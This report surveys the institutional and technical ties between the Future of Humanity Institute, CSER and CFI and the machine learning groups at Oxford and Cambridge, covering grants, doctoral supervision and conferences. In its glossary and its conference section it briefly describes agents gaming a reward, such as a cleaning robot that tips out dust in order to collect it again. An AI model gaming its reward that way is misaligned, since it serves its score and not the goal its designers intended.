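# Joint technical work between existential-risk centres and machine learning groups at Oxford and Cambridge

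## The three centres and the machine learning groups around them

An existential risk is a way in which humanity could go extinct early or lose its long-term potential. Between 2005 and 2016, academics at Oxford and Cambridge set up three research centres that either counted advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among such risks or made AI their whole subject: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), which Cambridge leads. Philosophers founded or helped to found all three. Both universities also have large groups of computer scientists, engineers and statisticians who build and analyse learning systems. It is hard to establish how much technical work these groups did with the centres, because people use the word "collaboration" for joint seminars as well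 as joint technical results.

### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, initially for three years. Its first funding came from James Martin, a writer on computing, through what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research institutes across Oxford's faculties. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, by the FHI researcher Sandberg (2024), is the fullest account of the years that followed, though he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. He puts the initial Martin funding and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. Up to 2016, the School supplied about 60% of FHI's money, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private donors supplied about 20% each.

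FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and spent most of its life in Littlegate House, near the centre of Oxford. Its closest neighbour there was the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. In the early years it had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they spent much of their time on the ethics of human enhancement, with funding from the European Union. AI was a concern from the start, but it became a main line of research only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risk. The chapter on AI outgrew the book and eventually became *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

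FHI's founding date is a poor starting point for counting joint papers on learning systems, because before about 2011 it employed hardly anyone to write them. FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic, when Sandberg counts around 40 staff, but even then technical AI safety was one subject among many. FHI's largest team ever was the one working on AI governance, meaning the policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use AI.

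The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. By its own account, its decline began in 2020, when the Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff.

### The two Cambridge centres

In November 2012 the University of Cambridge announced a proposal for CSER, a centre to study "extinction-level" risks from technology. The proposal came from Huw Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy; Martin Rees, an astronomer; and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. Price had met Tallinn by chance, and Tallinn told him that on his gloomier days he considered an accident with AI a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer.

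At that point the centre had no premises or long-term funding. According to a blog post from the following year, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, Tallinn gave a seed donation and Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities (CRASSH) agreed to host the new centre. FHI lent some of the time of one of its staff, who wrote the post and became CSER's acting manager. FHI and CSER also applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year programme. The four proposed principal investigators were Price, Rees, Bostrom and the economist Partha Dasgupta, none of whom was a computer scientist.

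According to its *About us* page, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) received its first postdoctoral researchers in September 2015, nearly three years after the centre was announced. As with FHI, the period in which anyone could have written a joint paper is therefore shorter than the centre's official lifespan. CSER's researchers have also divided their attention between biological, environmental and AI risks and the general problem of managing dangerous technology.

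CFI grew out of CSER. The University of Cambridge (2015) announced on 3 December that the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, had given £10 million for a new centre on the future of AI. CFI opened in 2016 with funding for ten years, and Price became its director. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director and before that FHI's administrator, had helped to develop the proposal. The announcement, which Cambridge's engineers reprinted as *The future of intelligence*, lists the partners as the Oxford Martin School, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley.

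Unlike the two older centres, CFI had a machine learning professor, Zoubin Ghahramani of the Department of Engineering, as deputy director from the start. Price described its research projects, each under its own academic leader, as the roots through which CFI would reach researchers in many fields. He was describing a plan for collaboration, which does not establish whether technical papers came of it. The Oxford link may have been weak or temporary, since a later fundraising page, the University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, lists only Imperial and Berkeley as partner sites.

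Both Cambridge centres are still running in 2026, and both are listed on the homepage of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which has news up to July 2026. They have belonged to the Institute, part of Cambridge's School of Arts and Humanities, since November 2023. Sonja Amadae, a political scientist who came from the University of Helsinki, has directed CSER since March 2025. Rachel Adams is executive director of CFI, and Stephen Cave, a philosopher, is its academic director and also co-directs the Institute. The original ten-year Leverhulme grant began in 2016, so it should end around 2026 unless the Trust has extended it.

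The Institute's third member, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, produces work that is easily confused with that of CSER and CFI. According to the University of Cambridge's launch article, *Ensuring technology benefits humanity*, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI covers the technical development of AI, while the other two cover its implications for society. A machine learning paper from the Institute after 2023 therefore needs checking before it is credited to an existential-risk centre.

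### The departments on the other side

The departments of Computer Science, Engineering Science and Statistics do most of Oxford's machine learning research. All three belong to the Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences Division, whereas the Faculty of Philosophy belongs to the Humanities Division. Yarin Gal leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group (OATML) in Computer Science. The doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS) admits a cohort of students each year, teaches them together at first and then places them with supervisors in the departments.

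Machine learning research at Cambridge is based mainly in the Machine Learning Group in the Department of Engineering, where Ghahramani had his chair, and in the Computer Laboratory, now formally called the Department of Computer Science and Technology. Both departments belong to the School of Technology. So no centre at either university shared a division or school with the machine learning researchers nearest to it.

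### Some machine learning terms

**Reinforcement learning** is training by trial and error. A program, called the agent, repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. Researchers usually write that total as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the successive rewards and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

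A **policy** is the agent's rule for acting. It is written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the numbers inside it.

The **reward function** is the rule that gives the agent its score. Suppose an engineer awards a cleaning robot one point for each gram of dust it picks up. A policy that cleans the floor and stops will earn less than one that cleans the floor, tips the dust out and picks it up again. The engineer wanted a clean floor but wrote a rule that rewards collecting dust, even though the mathematics is correct. Such mismatches interest people who worry about very capable machines, and they are also an ordinary technical problem that an engineering student can work on with a small simulated robot.

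A **language model** is a program that assigns probabilities to the next word, or piece of a word, given the text so far. It produces text by choosing one piece at a time. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, then commonly train it further with reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of its answers to build the reward function. At that stage the model is a policy, and its actions are pieces of text.

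A **preprint** is a manuscript that its authors have put on a public server, usually before any referee has read it. A **refereed conference paper** is one that a conference committee has accepted on the advice of several reviewers. In machine learning, the large conferences have much of the prestige that journals have in other sciences, and the smaller workshops attached to them generally have lighter refereeing. The same work can appear as a preprint, then as a workshop paper, then at a main conference, sometimes with a different title or list of affiliations each time, so anyone counting papers has to merge these versions first.

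### What counts as joint work

Ties between a centre and a department vary a good deal in how strongly they indicate joint technical work. A shared event is the weakest evidence, because a professor who speaks at a centre's conference may never think about the centre's research problems again.

An affiliation is slightly stronger evidence, because a centre has to offer it and a researcher has to accept, but centres can grant it freely. Under Amadae's predecessor, the historian Matthew Connelly, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a staff list with 18 full-time staff and 26 research affiliates. Several of the affiliates, including David Krueger and José Hernández-Orallo, are AI researchers with technical publications. Their affiliations show goodwill and some contact, but not whether they wrote anything with the centre's staff.

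Funding for a student is even stronger evidence of a link, because it supports years of research. FHI began a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students in 2018, and engineers and computer scientists were among the recipients. But a scholarship doesn't show who guided the research. A **co-supervised doctorate** has one named supervisor at a centre and another in a department, so a scholarship or a desk at a centre is not enough to qualify.

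The strongest tie is a co-authored result, which requires two definitions to identify. A **technical paper** is one whose main contribution is a theorem, algorithm, dataset, experiment or test concerning learning systems or artificial agents. This excludes much well-known writing about AI. The eight key papers listed under AI safety on the Future of Humanity Institute's site, for example, include philosophical essays and surveys of expert opinion. A survey of when experts expect human-level AI does not qualify, however influential, because it studies experts rather than learning systems or artificial agents.

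A **joint paper** is a technical paper whose author affiliations include both a centre and a British machine learning group. A machine learning group is a research group in a university department of computer science, engineering or statistics that builds or analyses learning systems. "Safely interruptible agents" (2016), which is on the same FHI list, is technical but does not count as joint, because Armstrong of FHI wrote it with Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind, which is a company. The paper is evidence of a tie with industry.

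This test is fairly loose, because one author may supply both affiliations. Suppose a doctoral student in Oxford's Department of Engineering Science holds an FHI scholarship. She designs an algorithm that lets a simulated robot learn its way around a building without ever entering a forbidden room, and she writes it up with her supervisor, who is also an engineer. She lists both the department and FHI as her affiliations. The paper passes the test because it is technical and both institutions appear on it.

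A stricter test would require a joint paper to have at least one author whose main post is at a centre and another whose main post is in a department. The robot paper fails this test because two engineers wrote it and its title page lists nobody employed at FHI.

The paper should not be excluded altogether, since the student might have chosen a different problem without FHI's money and company. But describing it as a problem that FHI's researchers and Oxford's engineers solved together would be a worse mistake than excluding it. The loose test is easier to apply to hundreds of papers, because affiliations are in print and main posts often have to be looked up. Its results should be reported alongside those of the stricter test.

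Both tests can also miss real help, such as when a philosopher at a centre suggests a paper's central idea in conversation and is thanked only in the acknowledgements.

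## Posts, grants and doctorates

Universities and funders publish their appointments, awards and lists of doctoral students, so these ties are easier to check than advice given in conversation. At Oxford, the records show that FHI hired technical researchers, raised large sums and paid for doctorates in scientific departments, but they show almost no shared supervision. Of about ten technical doctorates with a possible link to a centre, one had named supervisors both at FHI and in a department, and Oxford's web pages are inconsistent about that case.

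### Technical researchers at FHI

FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012, both as research fellows, according to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a wiki chronology. Armstrong's subjects included forecasting, decision theory and AI alignment (building AI systems that pursue the goals people intend). Dewey had a background in AI and machine ethics. Owain Evans joined in 2015 as a postdoctoral research scientist and worked on how a machine might infer people's preferences from their behaviour.

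In December 2015 FHI advertised several posts, including a technical AI safety fellowship. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity that funds research on AI risk, reprinted the notice as *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring* (2015). Applications closed at noon on 6 January 2016. At least one post required candidates to be able to combine research in philosophy, mathematics or economics, and to know the normative and empirical questions about existential risk. Few people finishing a doctorate in machine learning would have met these requirements. Jan Leike was doing technical work at FHI by mid-2016, which fits the timing of the advertisement but does not establish that he held the fellowship.

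Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker that became FHI's most important funder, wrote in *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) that FHI's proficiency in machine learning and biotechnology was "somewhat limited". It worried that this could make FHI less credible on those subjects, or cause its researchers to overlook important points. It was pleased that some recent recruits had backgrounds in machine learning, and hoped that they and later recruits would help.

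The criticism came from a source friendly to FHI. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, had been a research fellow there from June 2013 to November 2014, and FHI's staff reviewed the page before publication. Neither Beckstead nor FHI had an obvious reason to make the institute look weaker than it was.

Another of Open Philanthropy's reservations was that FHI's junior researchers seemed to work without much attention from a principal investigator, the senior academic who directs a group's research. It understood that Bostrom had chosen to spend his time in other ways, and thought this might well be reasonable. But in a science department the principal investigator usually supervises the doctoral students, so if FHI had few people in that role, an engineer or computer scientist would have found few obvious co-supervisors there.

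The same assessment lists FHI's technical collaboration with Google DeepMind among its strengths but mentions none with an Oxford department. A grant page may not list every partner, but a funder worried about FHI's machine learning would have had good reason to mention a strong tie with nearby machine learning groups.

### What the grants paid for

FHI's income grew quickly after 2014. The table gives the larger awards with some bearing on AI, together with the money for doctoral students.

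| Funder and date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | Long-range technological change and its social effects |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.8 million, to FHI researchers | AI strategy and safety, including a project on inferring human values |
| European Research Council, 2015 | €2 million | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy, March 2017 | £1,620,452 ($1,995,425) | Reserves and junior staff |
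| Open Philanthropy, July 2018 | Up to £13,428,434 over three years | AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy |
| Open Philanthropy, February 2020 | $939,263 | New DPhil positions |

Very little of this money was clearly for technical work on learning systems. The FLI grants come closest. Sandberg gives their total as $1.8 million, while the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists Bostrom's share as $1.5 million, for a new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre that he directed. If both figures are right, about $300,000 remained for Evans and any other FHI recipients. Evans's project on inferring human values is recognisably machine learning research. Bostrom's centre worked on both strategic questions and the long-term safety of AI, and the published sums do not show how much went to each.

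The European award probably funded work closer to decision theory than to machine learning. Sandberg, who worked at FHI at the time, describes a project called Uncertainty and Precaution, about how to make decisions when the precautionary principle is a poor guide. The chronology lists the award as money for AI safety and the reduction of existential risk, but Sandberg's account is more specific and probably more reliable.

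The Martin School's £1.2 million supported a programme on the impacts of future technology, which Bostrom also directed. The programme led to an early link with Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher in the Department of Engineering Science, who worked with the economist Carl Frey to estimate which jobs computers could take over. Their well-known estimate was that 47% of jobs were at risk. Their subject was the labour market, so the link is better evidence of contact between FHI's circle and Engineering Science than of joint work on AI safety.

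FHI planned to put most of the 2017 grant, £1 million, into its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million. Its annual income and spending were then each around £1 million, so the reserves would cover a little over a year and let it make job offers without waiting to hear about other funding applications. The rest was for junior staff, and the total also included earlier support for Piers Millett, a biosecurity researcher.

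Sandberg puts the 2018 award at £13.3 million, while Open Philanthropy gives a maximum of £13,428,434. The difference of about 1% may reflect one of the updates that Open Philanthropy made between November 2018 and January 2021. Open Philanthropy had committed only $12,250,810, which is about £9.4 million at about $1.30 to the pound, or 70% of the maximum. The rest depended on FHI's success in hiring, and a large part of the grant went unspent.

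According to Sandberg, the donation behind this £13 million award was then the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy. The award's biggest components were a training programme under Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, and money to recruit and keep staff in biosecurity and AI governance. It was not meant to fund a large machine learning laboratory, and technical AI safety was not among its biggest components, although its general heading of AI risk left room for such work.

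### Machine learning researchers inside the Cambridge centres

Cambridge instead gave people who already had posts in Engineering a role at a centre. Ghahramani remained CFI's deputy director until March 2021 and kept his Cambridge chair throughout. For much of that time he also worked in industry, as chief scientist of Uber from 2017 and then at Google from 2020. His appointment linked CFI directly to one of Britain's strongest machine learning groups, though it is less clear how much time he gave the centre.

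Adrian Weller, another member of the Machine Learning Group, led CFI's project on Trust and Transparency. This was a more specific tie than a deputy directorship, because he was responsible for research on a subject that machine learning researchers also study. It is the clearest case at either university of a centre putting a working machine learning researcher in charge of a project.

Weller's position also makes joint work harder to count. If he listed CFI beside his department on an algorithm paper he wrote with two Engineering students, it would pass the loose test for a joint paper but not the stricter one. A doctorate he supervised alone would not count as co-supervised.

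David Krueger had a looser tie to CSER. He ran a group in the Department of Engineering from 2021 and later moved to Montreal. He was one of the centre's research affiliates, perhaps simply because his research was close to its concerns.

These roles do not show how many Cambridge doctorates the centres shared. A count would start with Weller's and Krueger's students and establish who supervised and funded each one, and whether CFI or CSER gave them a desk. The Cambridge number is unknown, so the totals that follow are for Oxford alone.

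### How the FHI scholarships worked

The first Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) scholarships were for students starting in autumn 2019. They offered full funding and office space to up to eight students whose research sought to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

Students seeking a scholarship from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) first applied to an Oxford department by its January deadline. According to the University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme*, FHI waited for the departments to make their offers, then invited the candidates they recommended to complete a separate application. FHI's *Open Positions at FHI* describes the same order.

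The most complete surviving terms are in a reposted copy of the first call, *Future of Humanity Institute DPhil Scholarships for Home/EU or Overseas Students* (2018). Applicants did not have to mention FHI when they applied for their course. They could register interest with FHI, which would then ask the department whether a recommendation was appropriate. The scholarship covered university fees and paid at least £19,000 a year for living costs, for the length of the course, provided the student made satisfactory progress.

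The student also got a desk in the office FHI shared with the Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Scholars could attend FHI's seminars and working groups, some run by its Research Scholars Programme, a two-year training scheme for early-career researchers. They could also get mentoring from FHI researchers, including Cotton-Barratt, who coordinated the scholarships. The call for applications explicitly allowed supervisors who were not attached to FHI.

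The order of the two applications mattered because FHI chose its scholars after a department had already decided to admit them, usually with a supervisor in mind. An FHI researcher could still join later as a second supervisor, but the scheme did not require it. The scheme was designed to fund students and bring them into the building, and the records of individual students are mostly consistent with that.

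The scheme's first call covered 70 degree programmes across all four of Oxford's academic divisions, including law, history and neuroscience as well as computer science and engineering, so it was not mainly a machine learning scheme. FHI had only a weak preference for its existing research areas, which included AI safety, global priorities, AI strategy and catastrophic biological risks. Sandberg also recalls scholars in law, clinical medicine and zoology.

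A second round followed, and in October 2019 the longevity website Live Forever Club reposted the terms as *DPhil Scholarships available at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2019), with the same minimum stipend and a closing date of 23 February. For 2021–22 the Future of Humanity Institute offered up to six places. The first round and the 2021–22 round together offered up to 14 places across all subjects, though fewer scholars may have taken them up.

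The separate grant of February 2020, which Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* puts at $939,263, was for new DPhil positions. A three-year stipend at the minimum rate costs £57,000, so eight students would have needed £456,000 before fees. At $1.30 to the pound, the grant was worth about £720,000, enough for roughly one round of eight, depending on how many students owed the higher overseas fees. The grant was generous for a small institute, but spread over 70 programmes it could not have put many students into any one machine learning group.

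FHI also hosted technical visitors through an AI Alignment Fellowship. Fellows came for three months or more to study the theory or design of AI that respects human values. A machine learning student on the fellowship could have worked closely with FHI's researchers without appearing in a list of doctoral scholars.

### Who supervised the doctorates

The table lists Oxford students in technical subjects who had a tie to a centre, or whose research or collaborators suggest they might have had one. A dash marks a point still to be confirmed.

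| Student | Department or programme | Supervisors | Funders | Link to a centre | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sören Mindermann | Computer Science | Yarin Gal; also Allan Dafoe on OATML's page | Oxford and DeepMind | Dafoe's programme was in FHI until 2021 | Co-supervised, with conflicting records |
| Jan Brauner | AIMS | Yarin Gal | Cancer Research UK and FHI | FHI scholarship | Funded |
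| Ondrej Bajgar | AIMS | – | EPSRC and DeepMind | FHI DPhil affiliate | Affiliated |
| Three students of Alessandro Abate | Engineering Science (one), Computer Science (two) | Abate; one also with Michael Wooldridge | – | FHI DPhil affiliates | Affiliated |
| James Fox | AIMS | Alessandro Abate and Michael Wooldridge | – | Has worked for CSER | Employment only |
| Sebastian Farquhar | Computer Science | Yarin Gal | – | Earlier policy report with FHI researchers | Earlier work only |
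| Mrinank Sharma | Statistics and AIMS | Tom Rainforth, Eric Nalisnick and Yee Whye Teh | – | None stated | None |
| Michael Cohen | – | – | – | Sandberg counts him among FHI's staff | Unsettled |
| Ryan Carey | – | – | – | – | Unsettled |
| Lewis Hammond | – | – | – | – | Unsettled |

Mindermann is the only student with named supervisors in both a machine learning group and an existential-risk centre. OATML's page *Sören Mindermann* lists Gal and Allan Dafoe as his supervisors. It places Dafoe at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, so someone searching for FHI's name could easily miss the connection. Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to set up its governance programme, which left the university and became independent in 2021. Mindermann started his doctorate in 2019, so for about the first two years one of his supervisors worked at an existential-risk centre.

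The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Soren Mindermann* page, however, lists Gal as the only supervisor. It also has Mindermann leaving on 29 June 2024, while OATML has his doctorate ending in 2023. He could have finished his thesis some time before formally leaving the university. The difference in supervisors is harder to explain, but OATML is Gal's own group and is unlikely to have listed a co-supervisor he didn't have. Dafoe probably did co-supervise, perhaps in a capacity that the department's student page did not cover.

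Even if so, the case is weak evidence of shared technical research, although it meets the definition of a co-supervised doctorate. Dafoe worked on governance rather than safety. He was a sensible second supervisor because Mindermann was interested in the economic and political properties of machine learning, as well as in safety and in how systems behave as they grow. Mindermann had worked at FHI before he joined OATML, but FHI is not listed among his funders.

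Groups do publish the names of second supervisors. OATML's page *Jannik Kossen* lists Gal and Tom Rainforth of the Department of Statistics as co-supervisors of Kossen, another of its doctoral students. Abate is professor of verification and control in Computer Science, and his control and verification group, OXCAV, has a page called *Current and Former Members*. It lists six current doctoral students whom he shares with another named professor or group. One of these partners is in Engineering Science. The technical groups routinely shared students with each other and said so, which makes the near absence of FHI supervisors more telling.

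Brauner's doctorate is the clearest case of FHI funding a student without sharing in the supervision. According to OATML's *Jan Brauner*, Gal supervised him, and Cancer Research UK and FHI's scholarship scheme funded him. Brauner had trained as a doctor and was interested in medicine and infectious disease as well as AI safety. It would be wrong to credit all of his papers to either funder just because it paid part of his costs.

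Some students had a Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) title without any sign of FHI money. Ondrej Bajgar was a research scholar at the institute before he took up an AIMS place. FHI's *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists his funders as DeepMind and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a government body, but FHI also made him a "DPhil affiliate". Of the eight scholars whose plans were public, only Bajgar was leaving for a machine learning doctorate. Another, Chris van Merwijk, joined FHI's AI safety team.

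Abate's page lists three of his students as FHI DPhil affiliates. One was an engineer in the AIMS programme and two were computer scientists, one of whom he supervised jointly with Michael Wooldridge, a professor in the same department. The engineer may be Bajgar, whose programme and title match, so adding the rows together could count one person twice. The page also mentions people who arrived in early 2025, when FHI had been closed for most of a year. Evidently the title can stay on a page after the institute has closed, so the listing does not show when a student was in contact with FHI.

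Fox and Farquhar had connections with the centres outside their doctoral supervision. Fox says in his biography on the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *James Fox* page that he has worked for CSER and that his supervisors are Abate and Wooldridge. Farquhar was first author of a 2017 report on diplomacy and existential risk for the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism. He then wrote a doctorate with Gal on a technical question in statistics. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, thanks Gal for helping him become a scientist. His path suggests one way the centres may have affected machine learning at Oxford, by interesting people in AI who then went to a department to train as researchers.

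The remaining cases are less certain. Carey and Hammond both worked on the incentives of artificial agents, a subject close to FHI's interests. Their FLI profiles, *Ryan Carey* and *Lewis Hammond*, place them at Oxford and describe that research, but give no supervisor, funder or link to a centre, and similar interests are not enough to infer these details.

Sandberg lists both Cohen and Osborne among the FHI staff whom Parliament invited to give evidence. Osborne's main post was in Engineering Science, so Sandberg must be using "staff" broadly enough to include associates. The list doesn't establish whether Cohen held a post at FHI or was an associate. Details of his supervisors and funding need to come from his thesis or the university's records.

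Oxford had one co-supervised doctorate if OATML's page is right, and none if the department's page is complete. One more student had FHI funding. Another three or four held FHI affiliations, depending on whether Bajgar is one of Abate's three students, and some of them may also have had scholarships. The unsettled cases could raise these numbers, but they would have to turn out very differently from the rest to make co-supervision common.

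Formal ties are also a poor guide to who worked together. For example, titles and grants alone would not show that Sharma worked with researchers tied to FHI. On his own page, Sharma lists three supervisors from machine learning, Rainforth, Nalisnick and Teh. Nalisnick had been a postdoctoral researcher in Cambridge's Machine Learning Group, as he explains in the group's *Eric Nalisnick*. Sharma mentions no post, scholarship or affiliation at FHI, yet he wrote a series of papers on the COVID-19 pandemic with Brauner, who had an FHI scholarship, and Mindermann, who had an FHI supervisor. Sharma later led safeguards research at the AI company Anthropic, according to the alumni list on the University of Oxford's *People* page.

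## Workshops and conferences

Lists of posts and scholarships leave out people whose only contact was at a conference. FHI's Oxford meetings put it in touch with some well-known AI researchers and led to refereed papers and an influential policy report, but to no known joint paper with a British machine learning group. Most of the computer scientists who gave the main talks came from abroad, from companies or from a small community trying to build machines with general intelligence. Few are known to have come from Oxford's own departments.

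### The Winter Intelligence Conference, January 2011

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) held the Winter Intelligence Conference from 14 to 17 January 2011. Sandberg calls it FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, but only part of it covered AI. According to FHI's programme, the first day was on the unity of consciousness, the second mostly on collective and emotional intelligence, and the third on machine intelligence, with seven speakers.

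One speaker, Demis Hassabis, discussed combining neuroscience with machine learning to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The programme lists him as a neuroscientist at University College London, while Sandberg places him at the newly founded DeepMind. His talk is an early sign of contact between FHI and DeepMind, with which it later did technical work.

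Matthew Blaschko was the only Oxford speaker that day besides Bostrom. He talked about the statistics of the visual world and what they imply for artificial vision, which is clearly a machine learning subject, though the programme doesn't give his department. According to FHI's conference report, quoted in a discussion of *Videos from FHI's Winter Intelligence Conference*, Blaschko and Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan described the state of the art in machine perception and learning. A discussion followed about how having a body helps or limits an AI system. The talk was useful contact between an Oxford vision researcher and FHI's circle, but it was far from joint work on a problem.

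The last day came closer to shared research. FHI held a workshop on Bostrom's unfinished book, and participants had to read about 125 pages beforehand. The four sessions covered how an "intelligence explosion" might begin, what powers the resulting system might have, how fast events might move and what would happen by default. The manuscript became *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's book that departmental researchers may have improved, though the programme doesn't name the participants.

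### AGI-12 and AGI Impacts, December 2012

FHI's second winter meeting consisted of two conferences at St Anne's College. AGI-12, the annual conference of the AGI research community, started on 8 December, and FHI's own event, AGI Impacts, took place on 10 and 11 December. In a University of Oxford press release the month before, *Conference to examine dangers of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom said that a good outcome was more likely with "close collaboration between the best computer scientists, mathematicians, and philosophers".

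The computer scientists FHI had invited were an unusual group, however. Müller (2014) explains in *Risks of general artificial intelligence* that nearly all AI research at the time was on specialised technology, and that the AGI community had formed to return to the field's original, more general ambition. Close ties with that community would not necessarily have brought FHI closer to Oxford's engineers and statisticians. Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, organised the academic side of AGI Impacts with Bostrom, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led the practical organisation with help from Dewey, Armstrong and others.

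About 150 people attended AGI-12, and the vast majority stayed for AGI Impacts. Müller took this as a sign of the community's openness to questions of safety. It is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Goertzel, who chaired AGI-12, had offered its participants free admission to FHI's event, and they were already in Oxford and only had to stay another day or so.

The proceedings are better evidence because contributors had to write something that reviewers accepted. The table gives the numbers for the 2012 meetings and for a conference Müller organised in 2013.

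| Meeting | Submitted | Accepted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-12, December 2012 | 80 papers | 34 (43%) | 34 papers and 4 keynote lectures |
| AGI Impacts, December 2012 | 39 papers | 11 (28%) | 9 papers, one of them from a keynote |
| Philosophy and Theory of AI, September 2013 | 103 extended abstracts | 34 (33%) | 33 chapters, including invited ones |

The AGI-12 figures come from Bach, Goertzel and Iklé (2012), in *Artificial General Intelligence*. The contents list in dblp, a computer science bibliography, has 38 items (*AGI 2012*). Dewey, the only listed author known to have been on FHI's staff, was the sole author of a technical paper, "A Representation Theorem for Decisions about Causal Models". In decision theory, a representation theorem typically shows that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if it were maximising some expected quantity.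 None of the departmental machine learning researchers discussed so far appears in the list.

AGI Impacts produced nine papers in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, and FHI's researchers wrote or co-wrote two of them. Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh tested five famous predictions about AI and found them poor, especially the optimistic ones. Sandberg asked whether a computer emulation of an animal's brain could suffer and have rights. Both papers passed review, but neither is a technical paper in the sense used here.

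Other contributors wrote the papers closest to the mathematics of learning systems. Roman Yampolskiy looked at how an agent might satisfy its own goals in a simple but useless way, much like the robot that tips out its dust to collect it again. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov started from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learning agent in an unknown environment, and outlined a version that learns values from more "mature" systems instead of pursuing a fixed reward.

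Müller, one of the organisers, was promoting the field, but he questioned whether rigorous work on the risks of general AI was possible yet, because nobody knew what form such a system would take. He worried that the work could look "more like theological speculation than like science or analytic philosophy". A machine learning researcher deciding whether to spend a year on the subject would have had the same worry.

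### Philosophy and Theory of AI, September 2013

Müller organised his next Oxford conference at St Antony's College on 21 and 22 September 2013. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced that Bostrom's programme on future technology would co-host it. The first of the eight keynote speakers was Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, one of the best-known researchers in mainstream AI.

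Russell's subject was bounded optimality. A program is boundedly optimal if, of all the programs its machine can run, it does best on average in its surroundings, counting the time it spends computing. In the usual theory, a perfectly rational agent always picks the action with the highest expected value, however much calculation that takes. Real machines have limited time and memory, so a chess program that spends an hour finding the best move may lose on the clock to one that finds a decent move in ten seconds. According to the abstract in PT-AI's *Programme* (2013), Russell planned to review the case for bounded optimality and describe research on agents that make complex decisions over long periods.

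Russell's abstract is about the foundations of rationality, a serious technical topic on which he later published a chapter in the conference volume. The abstract doesn't mention catastrophic risk. His presence shows that a leading computer scientist was willing to speak at a conference run from FHI, but it is weaker evidence that he shared FHI's research interests at the time.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi was the only keynote speaker from Oxford. Murray Shanahan came from Imperial College London. The programme gives no affiliations for speakers in the ordinary sessions, so it doesn't show how many people came from Oxford's machine learning groups. Berkeley and Imperial became partners in CFI a little over two years later. Early contact with people like Russell and Shanahan may have made that easier, although both universities would have been sensible partners anyway.

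Müller (2016), in *Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence*, describes an unusually long selection process. At least two referees read each abstract without knowing who had written it, and then the authors openly reviewed one another's full papers, which eliminated nine more. The published chapters are mostly about philosophy and cognitive science, with a few on formal topics such as computability. FHI's main contribution was Müller and Bostrom's survey of when experts expected machines to surpass people at nearly everything. The experts put the probability above 50% by 2050. Müller and Bostrom both worked at FHI, and their paper was a survey rather than technical work.

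### Meetings that led to co-authors

FHI also held smaller technical workshops, usually with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the mathematics of AI safety. According to the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, MIRI led a week-long mathematics workshop at FHI in November 2013, and the two organisations held another in July 2014. Ten people from MIRI came to Oxford in May 2016 for a week on controlling AI systems. FHI and MIRI then ran a three-week series of talks, where Armstrong and Leike spoke.

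These workshops were much more likely to lead to research than the big conferences, since a week is long enough to work on a proof. "Corrigibility", a 2015 paper on designing AI systems that accept correction, came out soon after the first two workshops. Armstrong wrote it with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) and two others. But Yudkowsky had been speaking at FHI's conferences since 2008, so his collaboration with Armstrong may predate the workshops.

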